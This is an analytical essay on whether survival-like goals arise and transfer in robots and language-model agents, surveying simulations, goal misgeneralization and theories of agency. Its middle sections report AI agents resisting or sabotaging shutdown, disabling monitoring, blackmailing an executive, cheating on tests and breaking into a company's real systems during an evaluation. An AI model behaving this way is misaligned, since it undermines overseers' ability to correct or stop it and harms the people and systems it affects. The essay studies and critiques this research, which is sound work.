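A survival-like goal, in the thin sense of the term, has transferred from simulation to real machines, and the heat-aware robots are the best evidence. Their policies ran on real hardware without further training, responded to real temperature readings and prevented a failure that stopped or endangered the same robot under another policy.

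Regulating a variable can also protect a robot from problems that nobody anticipated. If grit in a joint made a motor run hot, the A1's policy would receive a higher temperature reading and could reduce the load on that motor, even though its training never included grit. Ashby's homeostat had the same advantage. This works only if the problem affects a reading that the policy receives and the responses it has learned still help. A cracked leg or a faulty temperature sensor might meet neither condition.

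None of these experiments shows a robot coping with a threat to its operation that its designers had left out. The failures of the A1 and the Khepera show that a robot can handle one danger without having a general tendency to stay in operation. They don't prove that coping with an omitted threat is impossible, since the A1 had no reading of its charge and the Khepera had almost no time left to search.

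Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, argue that an agent should acquire the ability to survive and reproduce before anyone gives it a particular task. They suggest this might save designers from programming common sense such as not destroying oneself, but they admit that it is an indirect way to solve any well-defined problem. The Cyber Rodents were an early attempt, although their designers still decided that batteries were rewarding and that an agent without energy was dead. Doya and Taniguchi extend the idea to software agents, for which they define survival as continuing to be used and reproduction as the spread of copies, so an agent could survive in their sense without a battery or motor to protect.

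## Do language-model agents carry survival behaviour out of simulated tasks?

Language-model agents carry some habits from one software task to another, and cheating is the best-documented example. The evidence that they carry over self-preservation is weaker, partly because many of the experiments used prompts that mention survival.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. It becomes an agent when a program repeatedly sends it a description of a situation and carries out the action it writes in reply. Unlike the hopper, which learned caution only by falling, a language model has already learned from human writing about hunger, fights and escapes, and from stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. It can therefore show survival-like behaviour in a simulated world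 without any training there.

A language-model agent's actions also transfer more easily than a robot's. A simulated leg only approximates a real one, but a command that deletes a file in a test also deletes a file on a working server. The physical part of the sim-to-real gap largely disappears, although outside a test the agent may have different instructions and permissions, and its mistakes can harm real people. When a simulated agent runs out of energy and dies, the program stops prompting the model for its actions, but the model is unchanged and may be running many other agents at the same time.

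### Eight models on a grid

Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell introduced in 1996, is a classic simulation in which agents with simple rules forage on a grid. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, uses a similar world of 30 by 30 cells, but language models make the decisions. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and producing a child uses 150. An energy source provides 50. Agents die when they run out of energy. They can also send messages, give energy to their neighbours, or kill them and take their energy.

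The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. The agents foraged anyway and made more long-distance moves than a random walk would. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, "reproduce" was one of only six actions the agents could choose from, so they didn't have to think of it themselves.

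In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. That was enough for an agent to stand still for about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour at once would roughly double the time. They ran this test with their default prompt and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either along a safe route or through poison.

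| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
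| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but it appears to have been six per condition, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations for sharing also fit that number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of six. Five of the eight models never attacked.

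The paper nevertheless concludes that all the models showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour, because some protected themselves, others had offspring and others helped the group. That definition is so broad that it's hard to think of a result that would have counted against a survival instinct.

### Is the instinct genuine?

Masumori and Ikegami write of "genuine survival instincts" in certain models, partly because GPT-4o attacked far less when the situation was described as a game in the prompt. They argue that its aggression in the default condition was therefore probably not just strategic play.

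But role-play would also explain the drop. The default prompt reads like the start of a story about two starving creatures, and the extra sentence turns it into a story about a game. A model that continues each story in a fitting way would behave differently, even though the energy rules are identical. The evidence for the drop is also weak. If six attacks fell at random across the twelve trials, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no drop, attacking in half of its trials under both prompts.

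The rest of the wording also suggests a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami tell the agent that it will "die" without energy and that it can "attack and kill" others. They give its age as "steps survived" and ask for its "thoughts and feelings". They tried milder wordings for the attack, such as "attack and eliminate", and saw similar behaviour, but they left the other cues in place. One attacker sent its victim a message that began with "Apologies" and explained that it needed energy to survive, which a character in such a story might also say.

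Other experiments use even more suggestive prompts. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks a model for the "superficial thoughts" it would show to users and then for its "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". A model that simply follows this request has to invent hidden thoughts, and selfish ones contrast more obviously with what it would show to users.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival heuristics from human writing. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it fits imitation at least as well as instinct. They leave open whether the behaviour comes from real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. A more direct test would keep the rules but change the vocabulary, so that an agent has "units" and its "session closes" at zero. If agents still killed to stay above zero, imitation of survival stories would be a less likely explanation.

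### Treasure behind poison

In the treasure test, agents were instructed to go north and collect the treasure within 20 steps. When the route crossed poison, the prompt included a warning that stepping on it would soon kill them. According to the abstract, compliance dropped from 100 to 33 per cent as agents abandoned the task to avoid death.

That drop occurred in three of the eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o-mini also ended at 33 per cent, but its compliance on the safe route was only 50 per cent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time. Across all eight models, assuming six trials each, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials (94 per cent) to 31 (65 per cent). The warning clearly reduced compliance, but the abstract's figure comes from the models it affected most.

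In three of the families, the larger model complied more often than the smaller one: GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4.1-mini, Sonnet more than Haiku, and Gemini Pro slightly more than Flash. This test therefore gives no sign that more capable models are more inclined to save themselves, although the paper warns, based on the attacks, that the problem may get worse as models improve.

The agents may have avoided the poison because a dead agent can't collect treasure, rather than because they valued survival itself. The three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 steps north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. If so, an agent whose only goal was the treasure had no more reason to enter the poison than one that wanted to survive.

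### Newer models in similar worlds

Researchers have since built Sugarscape worlds with language models for other purposes. *SocioVerse2* (2026) uses one to study how wealth becomes unequal. *You Only Align Once* (2026) puts 100 agents in a two-resource world where they must trade to avoid starving, and studies how cooperation spreads among them.

The experiment by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, is closer to the original question. Five agents run on small open models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and they pay energy for every token, or fragment of text, that they generate:

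cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(size in billions).

Every 2,000 tokens of reasoning uses 60 units of energy for the smallest models and 90 for the largest. Agents receive 200 units for correctly answering an easy exam question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one, and nothing for a wrong answer. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. Longer reasoning may help an agent find the answer, but it also brings the agent closer to shutdown.

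Unlike the 2025 study, this one names survival as the agent's primary motivation in the prompt, yet the agents did not always put survival first. In one condition, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in the other it was to maximise the total energy of all the agents. With the shared goal, agents donated energy to revive others, and sometimes did not survive as a result. When Hansen and colleagues added an easy way to sabotage other agents, the agents rarely used it, although some in the competitive condition gave others self-serving advice. In these models, staying active had no fixed priority over the goal in the prompt, but the models are small and stronger ones might behave differently.

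### Survival and ethics in a text adventure

A survival goal might also make an agent behave worse towards others. Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, tested this in a text adventure with a series of dangerous dilemmas. In each dilemma, the player has four choices and must estimate which ones it would survive. Two players were small neural networks that learned from the outcomes, one through an evolutionary method called NEAT and the other through a statistical method called stochastic variational inference. The third was GPT-4o, which kept summaries of earlier scenes as a memory. Training covered 1,500 scenes of increasing danger, followed by a test on 300 more.

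Each choice had a hidden ethical score, from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love, with self-preservation at a neutral 50. GPT-4o's choices became slightly more ethical as the danger rose. The correlation was 0.117, so danger accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in its scores. The result barely passed the usual significance test (p = 0.049), and the researchers ran that test on three players. Even if danger affected none of them, at least one would pass about one time in seven.

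Waldner and Miikkulainen also write that the statistically trained network turned to unethical behaviour when the danger rose. Their figures don't support this, since the correlation between danger and ethics for that network was 0.03 (p = 0.61). They did find that its exploitative choices were slightly more likely to end in survival, but this doesn't show that it became less ethical as danger rose.

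The larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the scenes, decided which choices were fatal, scored their ethics and was also one of the players. Its success at predicting survival may mean only that one copy of a model is good at guessing what another copy will write. The stories also tended to reward ethical choices. At medium danger, the choices that led to survival had an average ethical score of 51.5, compared with 41.7 for the fatal ones, so a player that chose only for survival would have appeared fairly ethical. At high danger the difference almost disappeared. The experiment gave every player the goal of surviving, so it can't show whether such a goal arises by itself.

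### Habits that spread

None of these studies trained a language model to survive and then tested it elsewhere. The best evidence that habits learned in training carry over to other settings comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut its designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

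In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat on one kind of task during reinforcement learning, then also cheated on two other sets of programming problems. They cheated less on the harder set, where cheating successfully is also harder. The cheating began at about the time honest performance stopped improving or started to fall.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that character training did not stop a model from cheating on new tasks. The model, gpt-oss-20b, was first trained to follow assigned rules or values, then put through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed cheating. It still cheated when given new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheat could pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also associates reinforcement learning after the initial training with much more hacking on identical tasks. It cites a 2025 experiment in which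 training on harmless cheats led to new kinds of cheating and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

When a model learns a narrow bad habit and then starts to behave harmfully in many other ways, the change is called emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to train the model on documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that it will not see its own cheating as a sign of bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this with about 56,000 documents and reports that it did not protect the model.

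OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that complex cheating had been reinforced and become more common during a training run for the main model involved, and says this "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the evaluation. It also believes that the agents' unauthorised communication started as a generalisation from tasks in which they were meant to work together. OpenAI drew these conclusions after the event, without a controlled comparison, but they describe the same kind of spread as the experiments.

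The motive seems to have had little to do with survival. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. It also found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group.

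A habit of self-preservation could spread in the same way if training rewarded it. Many software tasks end when a program crashes or a budget runs out, and an agent that prevents this can collect more reward, just as the hopper does by staying upright. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the prospect of being cut off when resources run out changes what a rational agent does. The reward-hacking experiments trained models to cheat rather than to keep running, so they show only that a habit learned in training can spread.

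### Side effect or self-preservation?

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, applies the instrumental argument to existing systems, arguing that the apparent self-preservation of language-model agents is a side effect of pursuing tasks. If a model has a task, understands its situation well enough and has the tools to interfere with a shutdown, resisting can simply be a way to finish the task. Chin reviewed tests by three organisations and did no new experiments.

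Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests, and in less than 1 per cent without the strong wording. This is the best support for Chin's reading, because the model resisted less often when the goal was weaker.

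Palisade Research had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from a conflict between finishing the problems and an unclear rule about stopping. Palisade suggests that training on maths and coding may be partly responsible, since it rewards models for getting past obstacles.

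In the third test, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave 16 models access to the emails of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair, and several models threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options.

The opposing reading, that some models tend to preserve themselves beyond what the task requires, also has some support. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again after the shutdown, and called this "survival behaviour". The maths problems stay unsolved whether the shutdown is temporary or permanent, so the task alone doesn't explain the difference. It could also arise because a permanent shutdown rules out every later task, or because the warning makes the story more dramatic. But Grok 4 still sabotaged about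 90 per cent of shutdowns even when the instructions put compliance above everything else, which is hard to explain by unclear rules.

Questionnaires provide a different kind of evidence because they give the model no task to finish. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It also cautions that choosing to keep running in its own benchmark, where a model has to answer KEEP or STOP, does not demonstrate a motive. A model's answers about shutdown may also differ from its behaviour.

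*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the instrumental argument that also affects Chin's reading. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals and still be a bad choice overall, because the agent has other goals. A coding assistant that has learned both to finish its work and to obey its operators has a reason to resist shutdown and a reason to accept it, and the argument doesn't show which reason will outweigh the other. This may be why the results vary so much between models.

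Imitation probably plays a part too. Chin reports that Anthropic reduced Claude's blackmail rate in one test from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. Claude may therefore have learned the behaviour partly from other stories, although the training combined both kinds of text, so the stories' separate effect is unclear. However, Claude was more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. That doesn't look like playing along with fiction, but the same pattern would appear if Claude behaved better whenever it suspected a test.

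Researchers could test Chin's reading by telling the agent, credibly, that another system would finish its task equally well after the shutdown. An agent that resists only to complete the task would then have no reason to resist, whereas one that protects itself still would. The test would be worth running on physical machines too. In December 2025, Palisade observed some resistance from a robot even though its instructions allowed it to be shut down. Chin gives no rates for that experiment, but the result suggests that a language model can bring this behaviour to a robot without the long training in simulation that the walking robots needed.

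## Do these agents have goals of their own?

To find out whether a language model is protecting itself or just finishing its task, researchers could put it in a situation where the two goals require different actions. They have already tested simpler agents this way, by training an agent in a world where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then changing the world so that they lead to different behaviour.

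### A coin in the wrong place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character takes the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle or a monster, or reaches 1,000 steps. Taking the coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

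This failure can be easy to miss from the score alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

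The skill carried over because jumping and dodging help the agent reach either the coin or the end of the level, and it had practised them on 100,000 different levels. Reaching the coin earned the same reward as reaching the end in all of those levels, so training didn't favour one goal over the other. Running to the right is probably also easier to learn than finding a small object on the screen.

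When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. This change gave them little extra incentive to seek the coin. If an agent ignores the coin but still runs into it in about half of those levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average, or 1 per cent of the 10-point reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

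Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their program compared the old levels with 50 new ones, for which it had no reward information, and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. After a person picked the right guess, further training raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent. The method is proprietary, and its developers ran the test themselves, so the result needs independent confirmation.

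### What was the agent aiming at?

The agent may have learned to run to the right, or it may have learned to head for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and removing the coin hardly changed them. Both networks learned from the same rewards, but neither learned to treat the coin as the goal.

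An agent that misses the coin could also simply be incompetent. Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One treats it as an agent trying to maximise some reward, which may not be the intended one. The other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to a movement. The path counts as goal-directed if

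average of P(path | reward) > average of P(path | rule),

where the averages run over many possible rewards and many possible rules. If such an agent also earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralized.

They checked the definition on a small grid, using paths they had constructed. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so they did not apply it to CoinRun.

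### When survival comes apart from its cues

A robot's goal could be to keep operating or to avoid whatever ended episodes in training. Every simulated fall counts against both goals, but they can call for different actions in the real world. ANYmal's simulator, for example, reset the robot whenever its body touched the ground. If the real robot were sliding down an icy roof, lying flat might save it, but a policy that had learned to avoid whatever ended episodes would keep trying to stand.

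The agents seem to have learned something narrower than avoiding the end of a level, such as staying away from monsters. Taking the coin in CoinRun ends the level just as death does, so an agent that avoided all endings would have avoided the coin too. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters. Their own agent jumped straight to the coin, ending the level before the monsters came near.

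Floreano's test with the moved lamp was in effect an early version of the moved-coin test, with survival at stake. The Khepera could still find the light, but the light no longer led it to power. A fairer test would leave the robot enough energy to search elsewhere.

An agent can also keep pursuing a means to a goal after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they changed the maze to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

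Staying upright could become a goal in the same way, if it helps in every training world and the agent keeps doing it where it no longer helps. This would still be only a habit of staying upright, and the agent might not protect itself in other ways. The small share of random coins suggests that designers who want a broader goal could include a few training episodes that end for quite different reasons.

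### Plans inside a Sokoban player

All these tests infer the goal from behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

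The network had trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. It had no built-in model for predicting the effects of its actions, but it had a memory and performed three rounds of calculation before each move. Each of its three layers held 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether these numbers contained a plan.

The researchers recorded the network's 32 numbers for each square while the agent played 3,000 games, along with what later happened on that square. They then trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict these later events from the numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. On new games, these probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network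 had already computed much of the information they extracted.

Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some games the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the pause.

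A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the numbers. They designed levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. For a square with numbers g, they replaced g with

g + w,

where w was the probe's pattern for a particular prediction. On the short route they added the pattern for "never". On the first square of the long route they added the pattern for the direction that would lead the agent that way. In other levels they did the same for the route of a box. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with trials that used random patterns of similar size.

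| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied widely in their effect, but the probe patterns worked much better on average in every layer. The network was therefore using these numbers to choose its moves.

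Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The probes and the altered routes give strong evidence that their agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the agent abandoned a bad route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but it remains unknown whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in other worlds.

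The altered routes also give us a little evidence about goals. The researchers marked a direction only at the start of the long route, and the network worked out the rest and still got the boxes to the targets. We would expect something with a goal to reach the same result by a different path in this way. But the puzzle always rewarded the same result, so the experiment can't show whether the network had learned the intended goal or a stand-in for it, since an agent can plan equally well for either.

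Nothing in Sokoban can kill the player, and the probes did not test for anything like survival. But researchers could use the same method to search a robot's network for a signal that predicts shutdown.

### Does a goal need something at stake?

Even if researchers found such a signal and showed that it guided the robot's precautions, some philosophers and biologists would not accept that the robot had goals of its own. They argue that a system has its own goals only if its existence depends on what it does. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) ask whether a Khepera robot is an agent merely because it can move around an arena. They define an agent as an autonomous system that helps keep itself in existence by adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings, and they set three conditions for agency.

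**Individuality.** The system has to distinguish itself from its surroundings. We call a robot one thing because its parts are bolted together and it does a job we find useful. Barandiaran and colleagues object that this makes its identity depend on an observer. If every observer's identity depended on another observer, the explanation would never end, so some systems must distinguish themselves, as a cell does by maintaining itself as a unit.

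Agency requires asymmetry, meaning that the agent is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. The energy for an action can still come mostly from outside the agent. A gliding bird, for example, gets most of its energy from the wind, but it is acting because small movements of its wings determine where the wind takes it.

To have goals of its own, an agent has to regulate its activity by a standard of better and worse that comes from the agent itself. For example, a protocell, a very simple cell-like chemical system, may stay intact by pumping ions out through its membrane, and it may burst if it pumps too little. Pumping too little is therefore bad for the protocell, whatever an observer wants from it.

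The hopper fails on individuality and norms. The programmers decided which numbers in the simulation make up its body and chose 0.7 metres as the height below which it counts as fallen. The walking robots that limit their own motor temperatures are a harder case, since they help keep themselves working. But their designers chose the limits, and the robots neither make nor repair the parts they protect.

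Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that being alive is not one of the conditions, so an artificial system could in principle meet them. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still ties goals and norms to systems that have to keep maintaining themselves.

The view explains why nothing seems to be at stake for a hopper, but it does not easily explain goals that have little to do with staying alive. A person may risk death to save a stranger, or spend years on a proof that makes no difference to their health. Defenders can reply that such goals grow out of more basic ones, but they then have to explain how a goal can still be the person's own when it works against that person's survival. The origin of the norms also separates animals from robots less clearly than it seems to, because natural selection shaped an animal's safe temperature range much as an engineer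 chooses a robot's. The remaining difference is that an animal's body breaks down outside its safe range, while a hopper outside its range only breaks a rule.

### Machines built to be vulnerable

If existing machines lack a stake, engineers might try to give them one. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines whose overriding goal is to preserve themselves by regulating the state of their bodies. They draw on soft robotics, where engineers have developed flexible skins that can detect and locate damage.

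Man and Damasio expect such machines to work better across varied environments and to have an equivalent of feelings. The Science News article *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* summarises the idea as building a robot that can sense threats to its own existence. But good self-regulation would not show that a machine had feelings, because a robot can measure damage and respond to it without feeling anything, as the robots with motor-temperature readings presumably do.

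Homeostatic reward gives simulated agents a reason to regulate their bodies. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, add a more precise idea of vulnerability: "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". In one of their simulated worlds, an agent that runs low on energy can no longer move to find food, so it slowly starves unless a partner feeds it.

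They wanted to know when agents would help each other. In their simplest experiment, one agent had food and could either eat or pass some to a partner that had none. Each agent's energy was high or low, and the episode failed and restarted if either agent stayed low for ten steps. The agent with the food hardly ever shared it, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. It shared regularly only when the researchers included the partner's hunger in its own drive:

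D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

The agent let its partner starve even though this ended the episode for both of them. An agent earns homeostatic reward only by reducing its drive. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent already at its set point can get a total future reward of zero at best, so it loses no reward when the episode ends. The same pattern appeared in two worlds where agents could move around. Being vulnerable did not make these agents care for others, and they helped only after the researchers made the partner's need part of the agents' own.

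Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest combining homeostatic reward with networks that have memory. They think curiosity and an internal model of the world might then develop without a designer adding rewards for either, but they report no experiments.

The most ambitious version is *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio. The paper starts from two facts about living bodies. An organism is part of the world, so events can damage its senses, its muscles and the brain that controls them. It also drifts towards death unless it keeps acting to stay alive.

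The argument is that an agent in this position can't foresee every danger, so it does best to keep many options open. The measure of this is "empowerment", roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later, which is zero once the agent is dead. On this argument, preserving its options for a long time requires the agent to understand causes that hold in many situations, which should help it to generalize. Other agents can expand or restrict its options, so it also has a reason to keep helpful agents in good condition. Eventually it may treat their welfare as part of its own.

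The step from self-preservation to care for others is the weakest in the argument. An agent that depends on others has a reason to protect them, but that reason weakens if it stops needing them or can gain more by controlling them. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that domination is often a poor long-term strategy. They also cite Yoshida and Man's result as support, although in that experiment the researchers supplied the link between one agent's needs and the other's.

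Vulnerability doesn't guarantee generalization either. A vulnerable agent still has to learn what threatens it, and it could learn a misleading cue, as Floreano's robot did with the lamp. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but offer no experiment comparing the two.

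### Does a reset count as death?

Christov-Moore and colleagues do not think an ordinary simulated death makes an agent mortal. In a truly terminal state, the agent can't continue and nobody resets it. The hopper is reset after every fall, so its falls are not terminal in this sense. They do not require the agent to have a physical body, since a simulation could also let its sensors wear out, weaken its motors or damage its policy, with no automatic repair.

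It's less clear what difference the reset makes to the agent. An episode's return excludes anything after termination, whether or not another episode follows. The policy also gets the same readings during a fall either way, so once training is finished, it would behave the same whether or not somebody planned to restart the simulator.

Because the simulation resets after each death, the hopper's network can learn from thousands of its own deaths. A mortal agent has to learn from near misses, from others or from what it inherited. Kanagawa and Doya's evolving agents, which pass on none of what they learn, are closer to a mortal agent. The agents in the large ecological worlds also die for good, but they learn nothing while alive.

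Even these agents probably don't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' criteria. A simulated agent may have to eat to avoid deletion, but eating does not produce or repair the network that controls it. The computer maintains that network until a rule in the program removes it. A simulated agent whose own activity kept its boundary and controller in existence would be a better candidate, though some critics would still say that only the computer is really at risk of breaking down.

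### Goals without a body

The opposing view is that whether a system has a goal depends on how it is organised, or on how well we can predict it by assuming it has one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of prediction the intentional stance. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the system is made of cells or software, or whether it can die.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent more exactly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

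Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Its chances of getting the cheese are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,
left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

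If we swap the two cheese probabilities and give the mouse a chance to learn this, it should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. A mouse that adapts in both cases is aiming for the cheese, while one that always goes right may only have a habit.

Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues say, the reinforcement learning training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different world. The finished policy generally isn't one, since its parameters no longer change. In CoinRun, for example, training with a few randomly placed coins produced agents that went for the coin, whereas an agent that had already finished training kept running to the right. Similarly, in Floreano's robot experiment, evolution adapted to the moved lamp,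 but no individual network did.

On both views, therefore, an ordinary frozen policy isn't an agent, though for different reasons. Kenton and colleagues also say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is close to the complaint that a robot's goals belong to its designers.

Some policies are harder to classify. A walking policy with memory can detect that its feet are slipping and change its gait, though only in ways it learned in training. A language model can adapt when told that an action now has a different result, as several models in the treasure experiment did when the prompt included a warning about poison. These models come closer to being agents under the functional definition, although they have no body to maintain.

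*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition and describes this kind of agency as functional rather than phenomenal. A system could therefore have goals in this sense without experiencing anything.

### Where the two views make different predictions

Part of the dispute is about words, and no experiment can settle that part. Suppose two robots have identical networks, sensors and bodies, but engineers have a backup copy of only one. Neither view implies that the robots will behave differently if their networks have no information about the backup.

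The views would classify some possible machines differently. For example, a robot might learn to recharge at a particular station, which engineers then rewire so that it drains the battery. If the robot noticed the change and looked for power elsewhere without further training, it would pass the kind of test that Kenton and colleagues propose. This would be good evidence that the robot is an agent that aims to stay charged. Barandiaran and colleagues would still ask whether the robot maintained itself as an individual, or whether people had built it, set its limits and replaced its parts.

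Researchers could test more directly whether vulnerability improves learning by training two groups of agents with the same reward formula and the same information about damage. Damage would make agents in one group weaker and harder to keep alive, while in the other it would reduce the reward by a similar amount but leave the body working. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, the vulnerable group should cope better with unfamiliar dangers and be more helpful to others.

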